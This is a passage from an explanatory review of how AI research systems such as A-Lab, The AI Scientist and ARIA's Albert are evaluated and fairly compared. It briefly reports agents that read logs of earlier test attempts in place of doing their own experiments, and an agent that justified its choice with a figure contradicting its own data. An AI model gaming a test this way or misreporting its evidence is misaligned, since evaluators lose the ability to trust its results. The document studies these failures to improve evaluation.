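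One of them, Robert Palgrave, told Chemistry World (2024) that the software's refinement was at a "completely novice human level". Susan Latturner, a chemist who wasn't involved, called the approach very interesting and worth publishing at a high level, but said that a knowledgeable person still had to work out what the laboratory had made. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project with Yan Zeng, had replied to the early criticism in December 2023 by posting more data in support of the compounds and accepting that a person could refine the patterns better. He wrote that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do without such help.

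In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, explaining that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They also reanalysed the patterns by hand, and referees reviewed the reanalysis.

| | Compounds made | Compounds attempted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original report | 41 | 58 | 71% |
| After removing one compound that was in the training data | 40 | 57 | 70% |
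| After removing four inconclusive results | 36 | 57 | 63% |

The claim that A-Lab had discovered dozens of new materials did not hold up. The paper's title, originally *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, now ends with "inorganic materials", and the text acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

The claim that A-Lab made most of its targets is better supported. In the reanalysis, the team checked whether any known substance could explain each pattern without the target, a check Leeman and colleagues had said was missing. For 36 compounds, none could. This doesn't settle the argument about disorder, because the corrected paper still counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. If chemists already knew that version, Leeman and colleagues would count it as an old material and might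 not consider the experiment a success.

For the design of such laboratories, the misread X-ray patterns matter more than whether the materials were new. Physical measurement is a strong check, but A-Lab relied on its software's reading of each pattern. If the software wrongly reported a success, nothing would prompt the system to try another recipe. The reanalysis by hand came too late to affect any of the 353 experiments. Better X-ray software would help, and so would a second instrument. Szymanski and colleagues suggest adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry.

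The yeast experiments have a milder version of the same problem. Growth curves are easy to read, and they clearly show that glutamate made spermine more harmful. The hypothesis was that this would happen because glutamate builds up in the cells, but it didn't clearly build up. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that the cells turn it into something else that makes spermine more harmful. They could see the discrepancy only because they had measured the cells' chemistry as well as their growth.

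### Which loops have an independent check inside?

Ding and colleagues looked for this feature in 24 research systems. They count a loop as externally validated only if something outside the system, such as a physical measurement or an independent checker, decides whether the next hypothesis changes. Nine of the systems feed their results back into their next steps:

- Seven are "mechanical". A benchmark score, an internal metric or an automated reviewer decides what happens next. Both versions of The AI Scientist are in this group.
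- One, Claw AI Lab, claims to have a closed loop, but the released material doesn't show how the feedback works.
- One, CAMEO, is externally validated. It is also the only one of the nine that Ding and colleagues describe as older than language-model agents.

The classification is a useful but rough warning. A second person classified ten of the systems by level of autonomy and agreed with the first on only half, although the second had read only the abstracts. The survey also concentrates on AI and machine-learning research, with five systems from neighbouring fields added for contrast, so it can't rule out that some laboratory with a language model has an independent check in its loop. Robin, which isn't among the nine, used its first round of laboratory results to propose more drugs.

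The Chalmers system isn't in the survey either. The table applies the same rule to it, A-Lab and three systems that Ding and colleagues discuss.

| System | What a physical measurement changes | Does it meet the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| CAMEO | The map, and so the next sample | Yes |
| ChatBattery | Nothing, because the search is over | No |
| MASTER (materials) | Nothing, because a computed score steers the search and an expert reads the results afterwards | No |
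| A-Lab | The next recipe, if the yield is low | Arguably, but its own software reads the measurement |
| Chalmers, first seven tests | Nothing, because the hypotheses came from the existing list | No |
| Chalmers, aminoadipate test | The hypothesis itself | Yes, once |

The aminoadipate test meets the rule because measurements of real cells, which no language model could influence, led to a hypothesis that wasn't on the original list. In one respect it is a better example than CAMEO, because CAMEO's measurements updated a map within a fixed set of samples. But CAMEO revised its map after every measurement, whereas Brunnsåker and colleagues report a single refinement. They also don't make clear whether the system or a person decided which experiment to follow up. In the paper's summary table, the new hypothesis comes from the acetic-acid experiment, but in the text it comes from the formic-acid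 one, which makes more sense because the regression predicts resistance to formic acid.

The Chalmers system is therefore a qualified exception to Ding and colleagues' finding that no system from the language-model era had such a loop. A stronger case would need many cycles in which the system chooses each follow-up itself. It would also need later predictions to come true more often than the first seven did, because a loop can respond to every measurement without getting better at predicting the next one.

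## How to compare these systems fairly

AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central one, Co-Scientist proposed a drug that slows one line of leukaemia cells, and a paper by The AI Scientist scored above a workshop's acceptance threshold. These results can't be measured on a common scale. Each developer also decided how many attempts to make, how much help to give its system and which results to report. Seven rules make comparisons fairer.

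### Compare like outputs

Each kind of output can go wrong in its own way, so a comparison should include only systems that produce the same kind. As Beneventano and colleagues point out, a program that writes single sections succeeds if its citations fit its claims, but a program that writes surveys has to do much more, so a test of citations alone can't compare the two.

Two systems may perform different tasks even if they produce the same kind of output. PaperOrchestra and The AI Scientist both write machine-learning papers, but PaperOrchestra receives finished results, whereas The AI Scientist runs its own experiments. Fewer wrong numbers in PaperOrchestra's papers would therefore not show that it is better at research. A fair test would give both systems the same finished results and compare only the writing.

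### Judge each claim by a check strong enough for it

Suppose two systems each propose 50 battery materials. An automated reviewer gives the first system's proposals higher scores, but when a laboratory makes all 100 materials, more of the second system's hold a charge. The claim being tested is that the materials work, so the laboratory result decides the comparison. Averaging it with the reviewer's scores would make the comparison less accurate, because those scores contain no information about how the materials behave.

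The same laboratory result would not support a stronger claim. If each test lasted a week, neither system has shown that its materials will last for years, so neither should get credit for that.

### Count every attempt

Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of producing a good paper each time it runs. If its developers run it 20 times and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one good paper is

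$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{20} = 1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

Developers who run a system many times can truthfully announce that it has written a good paper, even if it fails nine times out of ten. A rival that succeeds half the time but is run only once is less likely to have a success to report.

| Chance of success per run | At least one success in 1 run | In 5 runs | In 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 33% |
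| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

The success rate per run and the cost per success are much more informative than the best result. At $50 a run, a system that produces a good paper in 50 percent of its runs costs an average of $100 per good paper, while one that succeeds in 10 percent costs $500, plus the time someone needs to find the good paper among the bad ones.

Extra attempts can also make a result less believable, depending on the check. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, which matters for the success rate but doesn't make any theorem checked by Lean less believable. By contrast, if a statistical test wrongly passes 5 percent of false claims, the chance that at least one of 20 false claims passes is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$.

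Real projects seldom have one obvious number of attempts. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes six agents that produced a paper accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. The agents started from more than 135 published papers in three fields and generated up to 15 ideas per field. Models and people narrowed these down to four, three of which failed. The accepted paper is one success from four ideas, six runs (two ideas ran twice) or up to 45 ideas, depending on where the count starts. Trehan and Chopra published the whole sequence, so readers can choose the count that fits their question.

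### State what people chose, fixed or filtered

Agents4Science also asked its authors to rate how much of each research stage AI did, from A (people did at least 95 percent of the work) to D (AI did at least 95 percent). Trehan and Chopra rated their hypothesis stage C (50 to 95 percent AI) and their design, experiments and writing D.

Rating each stage separately is a good idea, but percentages can hide the decisions that mattered most. Before choosing the four ideas, the researchers asked the source papers' authors how good and feasible the candidates were. The system had an agent to decide what to do after a failed experiment, but people ended most of those experiments. They also edited the draft with Claude Code in two rounds. The second round was meant to tone down overoptimistic claims, so it affected what the paper claims even if it changed few words.

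King wants evaluators to class interventions by their scientific importance, because replacing a bottle of reagent is not the same as supplying the decisive idea. It also helps to list separately what people chose, repaired and threw away. In the workshop test of The AI Scientist, nobody edited the papers, but people selected among the outputs at every stage, so "no human edits" would have been true but misleading.

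### Equalise the base model, budget and tools, or report them

When a new system beats an older one, the improvement may come entirely from a newer base model or a larger budget. Ding and colleagues cite a study of web-browsing agents in which those with added skills and memory rarely outperformed a plain agent that could process the same amount of text. In another study they cite, four software-repair frameworks running on small models differed about ninefold in energy use, but all of them solved almost none of the tasks. Changing only the format of a prompt can also affect results, by up to 76 points in one study.

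To account for cost fairly, evaluators can either give both systems the same budget and compare their results, or set a target and compare what each system spends to reach it. Both methods require cost figures, which are scarce. An audit of well-known papers on agent benchmarks, also cited by Ding and colleagues, found that the papers reported almost nothing about the cost of running the models.

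### Say who adapted the systems and who graded them

Developers usually set up the rival systems themselves, even though they know their own system best. The 75-paper audit of ScientistOne and its rivals had this weakness, and so does the comparison in *AutoResearch*. Its developers gave their system and four rivals the same research objective of improving a program that matches satellite images with captions. They then audited the work and counted 5 confirmed problems for AutoResearch and 11 to 27 for each rival.

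The difference may be real, since AutoResearch has a separate agent that reviews the evidence without seeing the reasoning of the agent that produced it. But a raw count of faults can favour a system that does less, because every additional experiment is another chance to make a mistake. A fairer comparison would let each team set up its own system, and have outsiders define the faults in advance and grade the work without knowing which system produced it.

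### Weight claims by how well they are documented

Beneventano and colleagues sort systems into four tiers of evidence:

1. peer-reviewed publications;
2. preprints with technical material such as code;
3. official documentation and code repositories;
4. announcements or demonstrations without enough detail to reproduce.

A famous system can be in a low tier. For example, the makers of FARS present it as covering everything from ideas to finished papers, but Beneventano and colleagues give little weight to claims about it because the public technical documentation is limited. The claims may be true, but readers have little to check them against.

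The tiers are only a starting point. A-Lab's paper passed peer review at a leading journal before outside chemists found the problems with its X-ray analysis. A preprint with complete logs can be better evidence for a particular number than a peer-reviewed article without them.

### What developers disclose

These rules are hard to apply if developers don't publish the necessary information. Ding and colleagues measured how often developers publish it. Their search found 125 separate works, 35 of which met their definition, and they read the full text of papers on 24 systems that can run. A *seed* is the number that fixes a program's random choices, and an *execution trace* is a record of what the system did.

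| What the developers disclose | Systems | Share | Agreement with a second coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 of 24 | 83% | 90% for all released material |
| Prompts | 17 of 24 | 71% | Same category |
| Seeds or execution traces | 9 of 24 | 38% | Same category |
| How they selected the reported result | 16 of 24 | 67% | 60% |
| Any method for checking novelty | 9 of 24 | 38% | 60% |
| At least one point where people step in | 21 of 24 | 88% | Not tested |

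Leaving out the systems that predate language models changes the shares little. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the published code still works, which is far from certain. They cite an attempt to replicate 18 published studies of language models, in which none of those that could be run reproduced fully.

One person coded all the systems, and a second person coded ten of them from abstracts alone. Abstracts rarely mention seeds or selection rules, so some of the disagreement between the coders may come from missing information rather than vague categories. The second coding also can't confirm that the first coder read the full papers correctly.

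The weak agreement mainly affects the figures for novelty and selection, which are best treated as rough. The autonomy labels, with only 50 percent agreement, are too unreliable for ranking systems. The contrast between code and seeds is more reliable because it comes from the category with 90 percent agreement, and a few corrections wouldn't close the gap of 11 systems.

How much a developer discloses also doesn't show how good a system's checks are. CAMEO's developers released none of the material on the list, though it is the only system in the sample whose loop had an outside check. A developer can also publish everything about a weak check. Nine systems have a novelty check, but no developer reports an independent test of whether it works.

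### Right answers for wrong reasons

A system can also get the right answer but be wrong about why it is right. *Position* (Eulig, 2026) tested for this with a simulated light detector buried in ice. In the simulation, muons or electrons pass the detector and produce light. A coding agent had to find out whether the photons' arrival times reveal which kind of particle passed.

Physicists already know a method that works. A muon travels in a straight line and produces a sharp burst of early light, while an electron sets off a shower of particles whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. The useful quantity is the share of photons that arrive within a short time $W$ of the first one:

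$$f(W) = \frac{\text{photons arriving less than } W \text{ after the first}}{\text{all photons detected}}$$

With $W$ at about 1 nanosecond, this share is higher for muons.

Eulig ran the task 20 times with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight times with two Gemini 2.5 models, using four different prompts. A run counted as a right answer with a wrong mechanism if the agent's result held up on its own data but its explanation contradicted those data or was more general than they supported.

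| What the prompt contained | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 models |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and practical details | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| The question and a five-step procedure | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| The correct formula and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Two possible measures and a partly false explanation | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

The three Claude agents in the first row made the same mistake. They counted the photons in the first 20 to 25 percent of each event's time span, but the correct formula uses a fixed window.

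| Share of early photons | Electrons | Muons |
|---|---|---|
| First 20–25% of the event, at 10 metres | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| First 20–25% of the event, at 25 metres | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| First nanosecond, at 10 metres | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The agents concluded from the first row of this table that electrons produce the sharper burst, but the opposite is true. Electron events contain about eight times as many photons, so a few photons usually arrive very late. If one arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the first quarter of the event lasts 25 nanoseconds and includes nearly the whole shower. The method separates the particles well at 10 metres but fails at 25 metres, so the answer would have passed a test at the shorter distance.

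An agent that handles one claim honestly can still get the next one wrong. In the last set of runs, the prompt wrongly suggested that electrons would have more early light, and all five Claude agents rejected this after looking at the data. One of them then chose another measure, the overall spread of arrival times, and justified it by saying that muon light naturally spreads over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own data gave 6.73 nanoseconds.

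The zero for Claude with the five-step procedure is less encouraging than it looks because four of those five agents chose the number of photons or a statistical classifier without explaining why, so they had no mechanism to get wrong. In the five runs with only the question, no agent found a timing measure that worked at every distance, but all five agents that received the formula applied it correctly. A comparison should therefore separate discovering a method from applying one.

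Eulig tests an explanation by turning it into a prediction for conditions the agent didn't use as evidence. For example, if an agent says that muon arrival times always vary more, Eulig checks the data at 10 metres, where the two spreads are about equal. This exposed four of the seven faulty explanations, using data the agents already had. For the other three, Eulig recalculated the early share with the fixed window, which requires already knowing the right measure.

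Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so they may do worse on new cases. Passing them also doesn't prove an explanation, because a wrong mechanism can predict correctly in every case tested so far. One person classified all 28 runs of a single task, and the models are now old, so the study shows that this failure happens but not how common it is. MBZUAI's *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* describes a similar gap in CausalGame, a benchmark with simulated drones. Agents run experiments and refine their designs but rarely find out why some drones survive.

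### Virtual worlds with unknown laws

The agents in Eulig's test could draw on textbook physics. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), of the British research funding agency ARIA, prevented this in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* by inventing the laws. They built five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause-and-effect relationships, each with about five rules that differ from those on Earth. The details are secret to keep them out of future models' training data.

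A system called Albert explores each world through three to six simulated instruments. One agent makes the first observations, then others propose hypotheses, choose what to test and run the experiments. Another agent condenses the notes when they get too long. Albert has up to 24 hours to submit a theory, and Gemini and GPT models then count how many of the true rules the theory contains. People checked many of the counts.

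| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | All rules but one | All rules |
| Chemistry | All 5 rules | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

No model found all the rules in the last three worlds, but scores had risen a lot over the preceding six months, and later models may well have gone further. Since the worlds don't follow real science, these results are good evidence that a model can discover a rule by experiment. Every model ran inside the same version of Albert, so the differences between them probably come from the models.

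The scoring is too generous. Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times per world and counted only the best run, so a model that finds four rules in one run and one rule in each of the others scores as well as a model that finds four every time. Wrong rules don't lower the score, so a theory with three true rules and two false ones scores the same as one with only the three true rules, although a scientist would have to work out which rules to believe. Rowstron and Chadha want to penalise false claims in future versions.

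At first, agents taking the test could also see the logs of earlier attempts, and some tried to read them instead of doing their own experiments. This meant the runs were no longer independent, and the score partly measured how good an agent was at finding files. The team now isolates each run.

A second test applies the rules on attempts and budgets much better. Albert has to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible material. The first 15 experiments carry no penalty, and each one after that lowers the score. Rowstron and Chadha ran every combination of model and set-up 50 times and showed the full spread of results. Letting Albert write code, or pass general advice from one run to the next, did not reliably help.

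With code, Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average, but it used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. A laboratory might prefer Gemini if its experiments are cheap, but GPT-5.4 if each one costs thousands of dollars. Readers couldn't make this choice from a table that listed only the quality of the materials.

### Should there be one ranking?

Researchers disagree about whether to combine such results into a single score. Those in favor argue that a common benchmark lets people measure progress. For example, Rowstron and Chadha can plot one number against each model's release date and see that newer models do better. A shared test also stops developers from reporting only the measure on which their system does best.

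King argues that a single score would hide important trade-offs, for example when a system is highly autonomous but scientifically weak. He lists 14 qualities to report separately, including correctness, novelty, cost and safety. He considers prospective tests the strongest evidence. In such a test, evaluators choose an unsolved problem and record the system's settings, the information it has and any human contributions before anyone knows the result. An independent experiment or proof then determines whether the answer is right.

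King's worry about a single score is easy to illustrate with two invented systems:

| | Correctness | Novelty | Average with equal weights | Average with correctness counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| System B | 60 | 70 | 65 | 63 |

System B wins with equal weights, but System A wins if correctness counts twice, so the ranking reflects the priorities of whoever chose the weights. A combined score can also let novelty make up for false claims, a trade-off few scientists would accept.

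Common benchmarks also become less reliable with age, because once the answers are public, a model may have learned them in training or may find them on the web. Keeping the tasks secret, as with ARIA's worlds, prevents this but stops outsiders from judging whether the tasks are fair.

King's approach also has drawbacks. With 14 separate scores, nearly every system will be best at something, making it hard to tell whether the field has improved. Prospective tests are slow, and the importance of a discovery may be clear only years later. Once a solution to an unsolved problem is published, that problem can't be used to test newer systems, so an older and a newer system may never face the same problem.

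The two sides are closer than they appear, because King also calls for benchmarks of novelty, correctness, autonomy and significance. One of his examples, CASP, has most of the advantages of both approaches. This long-running test compares programs' predictions of protein structures with structures that laboratories haven't yet released. All the programs work on the same proteins, and none can look up the answers. Google's live flu forecasts have the same strength.

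A ranking works in these cases because every entrant produces the same kind of output and an independent measurement shows which entrant was right. Critics who reject rankings even when both conditions hold give up a useful comparison. A table that ranks theorem provers, paper writers and drug-discovery systems together meets neither condition, so it is better to score them separately.

### A comparison form

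The form below applies the seven rules to Harbour, an invented system that studies air pollution and hospital admissions, and compares it with a single coding agent that does the same job.

| Question | Entry for Harbour |
|---|---|
| What is the output? | Complete papers, compared only with other papers based on the same data |
| What can the system act on? | Text, a code sandbox and two public datasets, but no new measurements |
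| Base model, tools and budget | The same model, web search and $40 per run for Harbour and the coding agent |
| How many attempts? | 20 runs each, one for each of 20 questions, with every run reported |
| What did people choose? | The datasets and all 20 questions |
| What did people fix or filter? | They repaired two broken downloads, edited no text and discarded no papers |
| Which checks steer the work? | Error messages from the code (independent) and a model's comments on the draft (not independent) |
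| Numerical claims | An outside statistician reran the code. All numbers matched in 11 of 20 Harbour runs and 9 of 20 coding-agent runs, a gap that could easily be chance |
| Citation claims | Two readers checked 100 citations per system. The source supported the sentence in 91 cases for Harbour and 84 for the coding agent |
| Causal claims | No check available. "Pollution caused 4 percent more admissions" counts only as an association |
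| Does the explanation hold elsewhere? | Harbour blamed traffic fumes. The predicted weekday peak appeared in two of three cities it had not studied |
| Novelty | A model searched one database and nobody checked its verdict, so Harbour gets no credit for novelty |
| Cost per paper with matching numbers | $800 ÷ 11 ≈ $73 for Harbour and $800 ÷ 9 ≈ $89 for the coding agent |
| Who adapted the systems? | Harbour's developers set up both, which may favour Harbour |
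| Who graded the results? | Outsiders who did not know which system had written each paper |
| What can others inspect? | Code, prompts, seeds and logs of all 40 runs |
| How well documented is it? | A preprint with code, the second of the four tiers |
| What can a reader rely on? | The numbers in the 11 papers that matched, as descriptions of these datasets. There is no good evidence yet that Harbour beats the coding agent on numerical accuracy |
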